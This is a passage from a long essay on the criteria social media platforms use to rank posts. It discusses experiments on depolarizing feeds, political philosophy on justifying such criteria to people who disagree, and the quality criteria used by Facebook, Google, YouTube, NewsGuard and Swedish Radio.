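The fall in polarization was small. On a scale from 0 to 100, people felt about 40 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other, and the algorithms narrowed this gap by about 1.5 points. That change falls just short of statistical significance on its own, but the change in the full index, which also covers how comfortable people are having friends in each party, is significant. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. They expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a feed, because the extension didn't reach phones and gave politicians and journalists no reason to write differently.

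The gap narrowed because warmth towards the other party rose by 0.025 standard deviations and warmth towards people's own party fell by 0.028. Neither change is significant separately, but taken at face value, about half of the improvement came from people cooling towards their own party. Someone who comes to dislike both parties equally counts as less polarized by this measure, but it is not obvious that this benefits anyone.

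Taken together, the five algorithms failed to do users good. Well-being did not change, and people reported slightly worse experiences. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that more news about the other party may be depressing, and says that the team had no real chance to test the algorithms on users beforehand. Challenging Stereotypes also removed political posts that the platform had selected for each user, and some users may have valued them.

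The case for protecting others is stronger, though still modest. People felt a little less hostile to their opponents, and their general trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. But their support for partisan violence and their empathy for the other party did not change. The experiment didn't measure whether they treated anyone better.

Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic looks like the best of the five algorithms and deserves a further test, since it lowered polarization without a significant loss of experience. But nobody has yet shown that it avoids the trade-off. The margin of error for its effect on experience runs from about −0.053 to 0.021, so the loss may have been as large as the average for all five. The team also says the experiment was too small to tell the algorithms apart.

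It also penalizes anger less than its name suggests. Its score is the average of the six positive attributes, minus penalties. Full marks for a personal story add 1/6, while full marks for moral outrage subtract 1/18. If the daughter's post about the hospital got full marks for both and zero for everything else, it would score 1/9 and rank above a bland post that scored zero on every attribute.

The averages hide differences between users. The loss of experience was significant among Democrats, at 0.050 standard deviations, but not among everyone else. Participants who were not Democrats did worse on a quiz about true and false headlines, by 0.147. The researchers compared many subgroups, so either result could be due to chance. Still, Ahlstrom-Vij's defence of epistemic paternalism requires good evidence that everyone's beliefs will improve, and these results don't provide it. Even Add News,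 which supplied reliable reporting to improve users' beliefs, produced no detectable gain in knowledge.

### Whether engagement is a better guide to what users want

Defenders of expert scores often reply that engagement ranking doesn't give people what they want either. Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the new feeds cut time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20, but added 0.32 minutes on X. The extra time on X doesn't necessarily mean that people preferred those feeds.

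In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues measured how far the two kinds of preference differ. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

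Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets were also much angrier than the ones in the chronological set, and left readers angrier. Engagement therefore seems to be a tolerable guide to what people want in general but a poor one in politics, where researchers most want to use expert scores.

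Some forms of engagement reflect users' values better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the study of 715 X users described earlier. The values in the posts that people liked and reposted matched their own stated values fairly well, with average correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. These figures are based on only 961 actions by 149 people. If they hold up, X could bring its feed closer to users' values by giving replies less weight, without an expert having to decide which values those should be.

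Even if engagement failed completely as a guide, that would not show that expert scores are a better one. Milli and colleagues simulated another alternative by reordering each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's own answers. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost all of the reduction came from removing the other side's tweets and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. With only twenty tweets to choose from, there may have been few civil ones from opponents, so a real platform might do better.

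If the pattern holds, it is a problem for anyone who defends a depolarizing feed as a nudge. People's stated preferences support showing them less angry content, but not less content that is hostile to their opponents. On this evidence, a platform can't justify reducing the hostile content by saying that its users would choose this on reflection.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from a study of young American adults. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources but did not engage with them any more than with unreliable ones.

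The researchers interviewed 20 people, all of whom had shown a gap between the two kinds of preference. The test for a gap was easy to meet, because a person only had to engage with a low-quality post after giving that type of post at most one coin. Someone who spread ten coins evenly over eight posts would give most of them exactly one. We therefore can't tell from the study how common serious conflicts are.

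In the interviews, each participant arranged 15 posts into an ideal feed for an imagined liberal activist, undecided voter or young conservative. Most favoured accuracy and balance, and their feeds mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as a feed ranked by total engagement. Kim and colleagues infer that ranking by stated preferences need not create echo chambers.

Kim and colleagues' results may differ from Milli and colleagues' because Milli's Twitter users said what they wanted to read themselves, while Kim's interviewees decided what would be good for somebody else. One interviewee left out a darker post because "I don't think they need to deal with something like this". Another thought it would be good for the imagined reader to consider what most people believe. Kim and colleagues asked about an imagined reader to stop participants from giving flattering answers about themselves,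 but this also put participants in the position of a paternalist. Their answers are evidence of what young people think others should see, so a platform can't use them to show that its users want to see the same things.

An expert score can respect more of what users say if it is used only to break ties. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by each user's own answers, using hostility only to order tweets the user had rated equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. Users would have little reason to call this ranking paternalistic, because it never puts a tweet they didn't want above one they did. A platform that went further and hid hostile posts users had asked to see would have to defend that as protection for other people.

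## How a criterion could be justified to people with different values

Suppose a platform moves hostile posts down the feed to protect the people they attack. Users who wanted to see those posts can't fairly call this paternalism, but they can ask why the platform's view of what counts as hostile should prevail over theirs. Political philosophers have long asked the same question about laws, which also bind people who disagree with them.

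### Reasons that everyone could accept

The best-known answer comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. He thought that people who reason carefully and in good faith will keep disagreeing about religion, morality and the good life as long as they are free to. He attributed this to what he called the burdens of judgment: evidence conflicts, concepts are vague, values are hard to weigh against one another, and people's experience affects how they weigh them. If Rawls is right, such disagreement need not mean that one side is stupid or selfish, and a government can't justify a law to a Muslim, a Catholic and an atheist by appealing to a doctrine that only one of them holds.

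Rawls concluded that, on the most basic political questions, power over people should rest on reasons that all reasonable people could accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* places this requirement between consent and truth. A law can meet it even if some people vote against the law, and can fail it even if the doctrine behind the law is true. Reasonable people, in Rawls's sense, offer others fair terms, keep to them if others do, and accept that because reasonable people can disagree, there are limits on what they may impose. A racist's objection to a ban on discrimination therefore doesn't make the ban unjustified.

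People can accept the same principle without sharing a philosophy. In *Justice As Fairness*, Rawls hoped that his conception of justice might win support from "all the opposing philosophical and religious doctrines likely to persist", which he called an overlapping consensus. A Catholic might support freedom of religion because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because people should run their own lives. Each would keep supporting the principle even if their own side became strong enough not to need it, so their agreement is more than a truce.

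Philosophers disagree about whether the reasons for a rule must be shared. Gerald Gaus and others defend the convergence view, on which each person needs only a good reason of their own. On the consensus view, everybody must be able to recognise each person's reason as relevant.

This difference matters when somebody writes a rubric. Suppose a pacifist and a shopkeeper both want a platform to move down posts that encourage violence, the pacifist because all violence is wrong and the shopkeeper because riots ruin trade. They agree about a call to burn down the high street but disagree about an army recruiting advertisement. A rater can't score the advertisement without knowing which reason the rule is meant to serve. Some critics of convergence raise a similar problem about interpreting laws.

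### Whether institutions may promote good lives

Joseph Raz was a perfectionist, which means he thought political institutions may take sides in disputes about the good life and promote valuable ways of life because they are valuable. He would let a state use force only to prevent harm, but he would have it support things like the arts and public parks, because people need a good range of worthwhile options to run their own lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* quotes his warning that strict neutrality would endanger "many cherished aspects of our culture". A platform that followed Raz might rank choir recordings and science lessons higher even if few people click on them. It wouldn't have to hold that singing is better than science, because Raz believed there are many good ways to live.

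Perfectionists deny that such support insults people who have other tastes. They argue that people can revise their views, so an institution respects them if it gives them sound reasons for what it does. This defence works better for a minister who explains an arts grant in parliament than for a feed, which usually reorders posts without explanation.

Billingham (2017), in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, examines Quong's reply to the perfectionists that their policies are manipulative, paternalistic and illegitimate. The manipulation charge is that a government subsidising opera takes money citizens could have spent as they liked and returns it as cheaper opera tickets. Most citizens would rather have kept the money, so the government has altered their choices to get a result they didn't ask for. A feed does something similar when it gives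 the choir a place that would have gone to a post the user was more likely to click on.

Billingham answers that Quong's argument assumes citizens were entitled to the original arrangement. Raz would deny that they were, because he thinks people owe one another the conditions for running their own lives, and the tax helps to meet that obligation. This answer is even stronger for feeds, because a taxpayer can at least claim to have earned the money, but it is hard to see why anyone would be entitled to the order of posts that X's weights happened to produce last August.

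Quong allows an exception to his objection to paternalism for public goods, which markets undersupply even when everyone acts sensibly. He thinks this exception will rarely justify the policies that perfectionists want, but it may cover some criteria for feeds. Accurate information benefits people besides the reader, because a voter who reads only reliable sources still has to live with the result when other voters believe a false rumour. A score for the reader's own well-being is much harder to justify this way, because most of the benefit goes to the reader.

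Quong also argues that disagreements about justice differ in kind from disagreements about the good life. People who disagree about justice, he says, share basic premises, such as that citizens are free and equal, but dispute what follows from them. He calls these disagreements justificatory. He calls disagreements about the good life foundational, because the people involved may share no premise that could settle the matter. In his view, a government may act despite justificatory disagreement, because it can offer its opponents an argument from values they hold, but not despite foundational disagreement.

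Perfectionists reply that almost everyone values friendship, music and meaningful work, and that people differ only over how much each matters, which is the sort of disagreement Quong permits about justice. Quong answers that his "reasonable citizens" are imaginary members of an ideal society. They accept liberal principles by definition, but they need not value friendship. Billingham objects that a perfectionist could add some beliefs about the good to the definition, and that Quong gives no argument for preferring his own.

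Billingham seems right about this, and a platform has another reason not to rely on a definition, since its users are real people. Quong's distinction is still useful, because for any criterion, a platform can ask whether the people who object to it share the value behind it.

### Whether a private company owes its users such reasons

Rawls was writing about states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, he and Quong connect the demand for justification with coercion. A platform can't fine or imprison anyone, but other philosophers apply the demand more widely. Gaus, for example, extends it to any moral rule by which people claim the standing to tell one another what to do. This would probably cover a platform's ban on insults, but it less clearly covers ranking, which forbids nothing.

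The philosopher Seth Lazar gives a more direct argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Platforms make, apply and enforce the norms by which people communicate in public, which is a form of governing.
2. They can't choose to stay out of it, because every design makes some ways of communicating easier than others.
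3. Posting costs almost nothing, so the scarce resource is attention, and platforms largely control where it goes.
4. How to share out a scarce resource among people of equal moral standing is a question of justice.
5. Platforms therefore have to justify the aims they pursue, their right to pursue them and the way they do it.

Lazar compares a platform to an authority that decides which language a community speaks and can adjust it at any time. Advice to respect free speech would be sound, but the authority still wouldn't know what language to design.

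Lazar argues that platforms should serve interests people have whatever else they want from life, which Rawls called primary goods. His list includes gaining knowledge, acting together, finding a community and being treated as an equal. He also values a public that can form in response to power and hold it to account. He admits that people will still disagree about which posts serve these interests, and thinks democratic authorization is needed where they do.

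Defenders of the companies reply that users agree to the rules when they join and can leave if they dislike them. Lazar gives this some weight but points out that people who leave lose touch with those who stay. Many Twitter users moved to Mastodon in late 2022, yet Twitter remained an important part of public debate. Leaving also doesn't protect people from what happens on the platform. Even a teacher who has never had an account can be the target of a rumour that spreads there.

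Owners can also compare themselves to newspaper editors, who choose what to print and may openly support a party. Lazar answers that someone who shapes the relations between other people can't treat the rules for doing so as mere self-expression. This is convincing for the largest platforms but not for every feed. A Bluesky feed that one person runs and advertises as "only good news" is much like a magazine, since its readers chose it for its outlook and can drop it without losing their friends. The default feed on a platform with hundreds of millions of users is different, because it affects whether those people hear from one another at all. Few newspaper readers depend on the editor for news of their cousins. A feed's owner therefore owes more justification the more people depend on the feed and the harder it is for them to leave. (Whether the law protects ranking as free speech is a separate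 question.)

### Four criteria and who might object

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel considered the same problem for artificial intelligence in general. Gabriel argued that designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than try to find the one true morality and build it in. Designers could look for an overlapping consensus, perhaps on human rights. They could also use Rawls's veil of ignorance, asking what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, or combine people's actual views, for instance by voting.

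The table applies the first of these methods to four criteria. The objectors are invented, but each could be reasonable in Rawls's sense.

| Criterion | Who might object | The objection |
|---|---|---|
| No incitement to violence | An exile whose friends have taken up arms against a dictator | Some violence is justified, and the rule protects the dictator |
| Accuracy | A voter who agrees that a claim is false | A company should not decide which claims the public gets to see |
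| Civility | The daughter who wrote the angry post about her mother's hospital | People who have been wronged should not have to sound pleasant about it |
| Personal flourishing | A believer who thinks that shame can be good for the soul | The score rests on a view of life that the believer rejects |

The exile probably shares the main value behind the first criterion, that people should be safe from attack. The dispute is over exceptions, and a platform can respond with reasons the exile recognises, such as the danger to bystanders. It could also write an exception into the rubric.

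A greater risk is that a sound rule catches the wrong posts. Benjamin Laufer and Helen Nissenbaum, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that Facebook and other platforms have removed photographs documenting war crimes. Someone who posts such a photograph may want less violence, just as the people who wrote the rule do.

Accuracy is also relatively easy to justify to people with different values, because people need true beliefs for almost any purpose. The voter in the table doesn't dispute this, but objects to a company having so much power over what people believe. Bernstein and colleagues lend the objection some support, noting that demoting likely disinformation may also demote content that part of the population trusts and wants. A platform could partly address the objection by showing a correction beside the post without changing its rank.

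Personal flourishing is harder to justify as a criterion. Suppose a sermon leaves a believer miserable for a week but, in the believer's view, a better person. Under a score based on the PERMA account of flourishing, the sermon would lose points for positive emotion and might gain some for meaning, but the believer doesn't accept that the two can be traded against each other. This looks like a foundational disagreement, since neither side has a premise that would persuade the other. A platform could still offer the score to users who want it. It might also be able to justify to everyone a criterion that assumes much less about what is good, such as favouring posts that help friends to meet, because hardly anybody denies that friendship is good for most people.

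### Civility and justified anger

Two political theorists have given reasons to doubt that people of any outlook could share civility as a value. One of them, Nancy Fraser, argued in *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990) that the public debate of earlier centuries was never as open as its admirers supposed. Its rules of style and decorum were marks of status, so people without the right education or manners found it hard to get a hearing even when nobody formally excluded them.

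Fraser called the separate spaces counterpublics. There, people can work out in their own words what is wrong and then take the argument to everyone else. Her main example was American feminism, which produced terms such as "sexism" and "sexual harassment". Many people must have found these terms rude at first, since feminists used them to accuse respectable men of wrongdoing. A civility score trained on the taste of the time might well have lowered the ranking of posts that used them.

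The other theorist is Chantal Mouffe, who defends an "agonistic" view of democracy, from the Greek word for a contest. *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) argues that political conflict can't be eliminated and that every consensus leaves somebody out. Mouffe thinks democracy should give political passions an outlet and turn enemies into adversaries, who fight hard but accept each other's right to exist. On this view, a feed that calms people down may help whoever is already winning.

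This is also an objection to Rawls, because saying that all reasonable people agree implies that anyone who disagrees is unreasonable. But Mouffe also limits who counts as an adversary. Adversaries, as she describes them, share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these require, which is very close to what Quong calls a justificatory disagreement. A platform could therefore accept much of her argument and still rank a post lower for denying its opponents any place in public life. Her argument is a reason not to penalise a post for its tone when it only attacks what its opponents have done.

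Lazar reaches a similar position from a different starting point. He rejects even the mild norm, proposed by Joshua Cohen and Archon Fung, that people should defend their views by appealing to the common good. Making such arguments well may depend more on cleverness than on having a good case, and privileged people will generally find them easier to make. He asks only that people tolerate one another enough to talk, and trust one another enough to accept a fair decision that goes against them.

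Some evidence suggests that a civility score would affect political groups unequally. In *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025) analysed how more than 13 million Twitter users shared about 1.3 million messages from members of Congress between 2009 and 2019. Liberals shared messages that a standard classifier rated as more toxic than the ones conservatives shared. Those messages may have been more toxic, or the classifier may have reacted to the subjects that liberals cared about. Either way, a feed that used such a classifier could have reduced the reach of the messages liberals shared more than those conservatives shared.

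Defenders of civility can fairly reply that abuse also silences people. Someone behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, who might turn out to be either the daughter who wrote the post or a nurse threatened because of it, would want a rule that protected both. Such a rule would penalise threats and abuse aimed at individuals but not anger at an institution or at what its managers had done. It would be harder to apply than a general politeness score but much easier to defend.

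Stray and colleagues, who tested five alternative feeds in an experiment, cite agonistic theory in support of their work. They write that they aim to turn destructive conflict into constructive conflict, not to eliminate conflict or enforce consensus. *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, an earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Stray, Ravi Iyer and Helena Puig Larrauri, explains the distinction. Constructive conflict can be part of important social change, while in destructive conflict people's positions become more tied to their identity and harder to resolve.

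This statement of aims answers the charge that they want everyone to agree. But identity is a problematic sign of destructive conflict, because counterpublics often form around a shared identity. Feminists, for example, had to come to see themselves as women with a common cause before they could campaign for it.

The fall in hostility that Stray and colleagues measured is also inconclusive, because people may be arguing better or may have stopped caring who wins. To tell which, researchers could measure whether people still go to meetings, sign petitions and get answers from those in charge.

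A platform may be able to reduce polarization without penalising anybody's tone. In a study by Stray and colleagues, a feed that added reliable news lowered polarization about as much as one that demoted moral outrage and insults. They conclude that demoting content isn't strictly necessary. However, the news feed made users' experience worse, and someone still had to decide which outlets were reliable.

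### What people say feeds should promote

Surveys can show whether it is at all plausible that everyone could accept a criterion. They can't show that the criterion is justifiable in Rawls's sense, because actual people may reject it for bad reasons or accept it without much thought. In *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, Rathje and colleagues surveyed 511 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Most participants thought that divisive posts, moral outrage and misinformation were likely to go viral but should not, and that accurate, nuanced and educational posts should go viral but were unlikely to. These opinions were only weakly related to participants' politics.

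This gives some hope of an overlapping consensus, and it suggests that engagement ranking does not promote what people think a feed should promote. But the questions were about types of content, so a person who says that moral outrage should not go viral may be thinking of other people's outrage and regard their own as telling the truth about a scandal.

Agreement that feeds should promote "constructive" posts can hide disagreement about which posts are constructive. Suppose every supporter of two parties says in a survey that feeds should promote constructive posts. Researchers then show both groups the same ten posts about a strike. Each group picks six as constructive, but only two posts are on both lists. A feed that followed either group's list would promote four posts that the other group had left out.

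Accuracy is a similar case. Respondents to the survey by Rathje and colleagues widely supported promoting accurate content, but in the study of 27 news outlets described earlier, Republicans tended to have less trust in the outlets that experts rated as more credible.

Two sides can disagree about a post even when they give it the same label. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) showed each of 1,120 Democrats and Republicans one headline that suited their own party and one that suited the other, and told them that fact-checkers had found both false.

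| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

Participants still rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate, more often when a headline suited their own side. But the gap between the parties was about as large among people who agreed that a headline was false. So most of the gap comes from disagreement about what platforms should do about falsehood. Appel and colleagues suggest that this disagreement may come from people's deeper values or from what their parties' leaders tell them. If it comes from the leaders, it could change fairly quickly.

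Party loyalty also affected Democrats' choices. They wanted to remove 75% of the false headlines that suited Republicans but only 64% of those that suited their own side. Republicans made no such distinction. This is some evidence that people apply an accuracy rule more strictly to their opponents, though the effect is much smaller than the gap between the parties.

Kozyreva and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*. Of the four subjects they asked about, Holocaust denial was the only one on which factual beliefs were similar across party lines. Appel and colleagues report that the parties still differed by 30% over whether to remove it.

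In both studies, people were asked about removing posts, which is harsher than ranking them lower in the feed. Some of the Republicans who called removal censorship might accept a platform that moved false headlines down or stopped promoting them. Others might think that secretly moving a post down is worse than openly deleting it.

The participants in these surveys were also all American, while the largest platforms apply their criteria worldwide. Maasai, Inughuit and American participants may approve of the same character strengths by name, but Laufer and Nissenbaum note that standards for acceptable content vary with culture, community and context. People from different countries are therefore likely to agree less on particular posts than on general words for good character.

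To find out whether people could accept its criterion, a platform should ask them about specific posts. It could show users from several countries and political camps the same twenty posts, tell them how far the score would move each one, and ask whether they could accept the result. It should also ask those who say no for their reasons, because a better rubric may resolve objections to a few of the posts but can't resolve an objection to the whole idea.

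## Criteria set by companies, professional raters and governments

Few of the criteria that feeds use today have gone through such a test. Companies wrote most of them, professional raters wrote others, and governments have started to require some and restrict others. These authorities differ in who applies their criteria, what the criteria affect, and whether anyone affected can appeal.

### What Facebook counted as meaningful

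In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions", mainly conversations among friends and family. He cited research suggesting that connecting with people we care about is good for our well-being, and said he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook.

Facebook wrote the criterion for scoring posts, and its software applied it. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), Hagey and Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal reported that a like counted for 1 point, a plain reshare for 5 and a substantial comment for 30, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected. Users and publishers could not see or contest a post's total.

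Many people would accept the criterion, but the points had the same flaw as X's weight for replies, because they did not distinguish kind comments from furious ones. A birth announcement with 40 likes and two long comments would get 100 points, while an insult to the mayor with six long, angry comments would get 180 and count as a more meaningful interaction.

According to Hagey and Horwitz, Facebook's own researchers wrote in 2019 that staff of one Polish party estimated the new ranking had shifted their posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta, told Hendrix that publishers also complained that Facebook's incentives led them to produce things they weren't proud of.

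As a partial fix, staff proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts its software predicted people would reshare widely. Facebook did this for political and health posts. Zuckerberg was reluctant to go further if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions", a points score that had begun as a measure of something good but had become a company target that managers protected. Jonathan Stray told Hendrix that two other platforms, which he could not name, said at a workshop that they had also reduced the role of engagement for political posts.

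### How a commercial target limits a criterion

Roose, Isaac and Frenkel of the New York Times report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (2020) that Facebook also asked users directly whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". The company found that users were more likely to judge widely seen posts bad. Engineers trained a model to predict users' answers and ranked posts lower if the model predicted that users would judge them bad.

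The demotion worked, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a weaker version, which left more of the bad posts in place but didn't reduce visits, and the company adopted it. Users had supplied the judgements, but the company decided how much they would count, without having to dispute them.

The invented figures below show how such a decision works.

| Strength of demotion | Fall in views of "bad" posts | Change in visits |
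|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | None |
| Medium | 12% | −0.1% |
| Strong | 20% | −0.3% |

Engineers must choose the weak version if managers allow no loss of visits, but can choose the medium one if managers allow a loss of 0.1%. Managers who allow no loss therefore give up three-quarters of the possible improvement to save 0.3% of visits. In doing so they judge how much the criterion is worth, and the rubric does not include that judgement.

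The period over which a company measures visits matters too. In 2019, Facebook tested removing all its existing quality scores from a feed. Stray told Hendrix that people used the platform less without them. But Iyer explained that the scores reduced engagement at first, and that their benefit took two years to appear. He said it is hard to convince someone to accept worse metrics now for a benefit in two years. If other platforms are similar, some of the conflict between quality and profit comes from judging changes too soon. Measuring for longer wouldn't help a criterion that permanently reduces visits, however much good it did.

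Companies can also drop a criterion whenever they like. In February 2024, Meta said that Instagram and Threads would stop recommending political content from accounts users didn't follow unless users asked for it. In January 2025, it began bringing such content back and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. There are arguments for and against recommending political content, but users had no say in either decision.

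### The guidelines that Google and YouTube publish

Google is more open about its criteria for search results. It publishes its instructions for the thousands of people it pays to rate results, and the September 2025 edition runs to more than 180 pages. Raters judge how well a result meets the searcher's need and separately rate the quality of the page from "Lowest" to "Highest". For quality, they consider the creator's experience, expertise and authoritativeness, and above all whether the page can be trusted. The standards are stricter for pages that could affect someone's health, money or safety. Google also tells raters to keep their own political and religious views out of their ratings.

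Google says these ratings don't directly change any page's position. Engineers use them to judge whether a proposed change to the ranking software improves the results, so the criteria influence which software Google adopts. This indirect influence is hard to appeal. A website owner can ask Google to reconsider a penalty its staff imposed by hand, but if new software ranks the site lower, there is no individual decision to contest.

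Publishing the criteria has made some failures easier to trace. In December 2016, Carole Cadwalladr reported in the Observer that Google's top result for a question about whether the Holocaust happened was a neo-Nazi page denying it. In March 2017, Google added instructions for raters to flag upsetting or offensive results and included Holocaust denial as an example. Outsiders could read the new wording and judge whether it addressed the problem.

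YouTube's principles for children's videos are closer to an expert score for well-being. The company says it created them with specialists in children's media and child development. Videos count as high quality if they encourage good behaviour, curiosity, creativity or an interest in the real world. Marks of low quality include heavy advertising, sensationalism, false claims to be educational, and strange uses of children's characters, such as the disturbing cartoon imitations that journalists found on the site in 2017. In January 2026, YouTube added principles for teenagers' videos, which it developed with its youth advisers and a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles.

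YouTube says it uses these principles to recommend high-quality children's videos more and low-quality ones less. A channel that mainly makes low-quality children's videos can also lose its share of advertising revenue, though its owner can appeal. But YouTube doesn't show creators a quality score for each video or say how much quality counts in its recommendations, so a creator whose audience shrinks can't tell whether the principles are the cause.

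Criteria for young viewers are easier to defend against charges of paternalism, because most people think adults should make some choices for a six-year-old. This argument weakens as viewers get older. A seventeen-year-old who likes bleak films may know better than the specialists what is enriching.

Other companies describe their quality signals only in general terms. Stray told Hendrix that LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice", and that Facebook uses scores from professional raters. A user could not tell from either description which posts would do well.

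### NewsGuard's nine criteria

NewsGuard, an American company founded in 2018, employs journalists to rate news websites. Its customers include advertisers who don't want to pay for space beside false stories, so an outlet with a low rating can lose advertising money as well as readers. The company writes its own criteria and publishes how many points each is worth.

| NewsGuard's criterion | Points |
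|---|---|
| Does not repeatedly publish false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
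| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard passes or fails a site on each criterion, for a maximum of 100 points. It calls sites that score 75 or more at least "generally credible" and advises caution with those below 60.

Under these weights, a site that repeatedly publishes falsehoods but meets every other criterion scores 78, while an accurate site that fails only the four criteria on disclosure and labelling (the last four in the table) scores 75. In practice, a site that keeps publishing falsehoods would probably fail on responsible reporting too, which would lower its score to 60. Even so, a critic could reasonably say that publishing falsehoods should lower a score by more than 22 points.

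NewsGuard says it contacts a site before failing it on any criterion and publishes the site's response with the rating. A site that changes its practices can earn the points back. This right of reply helps when an analyst has made a mistake, although NewsGuard itself decides the complaint. The right of reply does little for a site that rejects the criterion itself. Exiled reporters who hide their names to protect relatives at home could explain why and still lose 5 points if the analyst made no exception.

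Conservative critics say NewsGuard is biased against them. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, compared NewsGuard's scores for left-leaning and right-leaning outlets and found that the left-leaning ones scored roughly 25 points higher. The gap alone doesn't prove bias, because it would also appear if the right-leaning outlets in the comparison published more false stories.

In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023), Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings, including NewsGuard's, and found that they largely agreed. NewsGuard's ratings are therefore unlikely to be unusual, but professional raters could share a bias.

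*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh et al., 2024) used ratings from ordinary people as well as professionals. It found that Twitter users who had shared pro-Trump hashtags in 2020 shared more links to low-quality sites than users who had shared pro-Biden ones. The difference remained when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites, and even when only Republicans did, so a gap between left and right can arise without biased raters.

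That evidence concerns the general pattern, and NewsGuard could still be too hard on particular conservative sites. A more direct test would have analysts reapply the criteria to similarly serious errors from outlets on both sides, with the outlets' names removed. If the scores changed mainly for one side, the critics would have a much stronger case.

### The US government's action against NewsGuard

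The dispute has since reached the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency for competition and consumer protection. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that in November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. In May 2025, the agency demanded records covering NewsGuard's methods, its communications and the outlets it had rated since 2018. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages, and the FTC's staff asked for more.

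In February 2026, NewsGuard sued, calling the FTC's demand unconstitutional retaliation for its journalism. When the FTC rejected the company's petition to cancel the demand, it denied retaliating. It then withdrew the demand on 16 April. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reports that the agency also dropped its demands to two other groups that track misinformation.

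NewsGuard's difficulties continued after the withdrawal. The FTC had settled with the advertising companies Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, which may no longer direct clients' money according to views about the "veracity of news reporting" or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless a client explicitly asks. Omnicom had accepted similar terms as a condition of a merger. NewsGuard says these agreements prevent it from selling its ratings to agencies. In April, a judge refused to block the FTC's actions, finding that NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker lists the case as ongoing.

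The FTC's terms have some merit. If four big agencies apply the same ratings to every client by default, an outlet with a low score could lose much of its income without any single advertiser having chosen to avoid it. Requiring the client to ask for the ratings leaves the decision to the advertiser, who is paying for the ads. But the terms single out judgements about truth and professional standards, while an agency can still steer money by price or audience size without asking anyone. By discouraging one criterion in this way, the government also influences which criteria prevail.

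### Journalists who score their own stories

Editors at Swedish Radio, the national public broadcaster, label each story when they publish it, according to Olle Zachrison, who led its work on digital news. They rate how important the news is, how long it will stay relevant, and how well it meets the broadcaster's public-service aims, such as reporting from the scene and letting the people affected be heard. Software then uses the labels to order stories in the broadcaster's app.

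Swedish Radio's arrangement is one of the easier ones to justify. The score affects only stories that Swedish Radio produced, so no outsider loses an audience because of it, and listeners who dislike the selection can go elsewhere. The criteria also have some democratic backing, because the terms of the broadcaster's licence follow from decisions of the Swedish parliament. The journalists who apply the criteria know the story and can weigh things that a model reading the text might miss.

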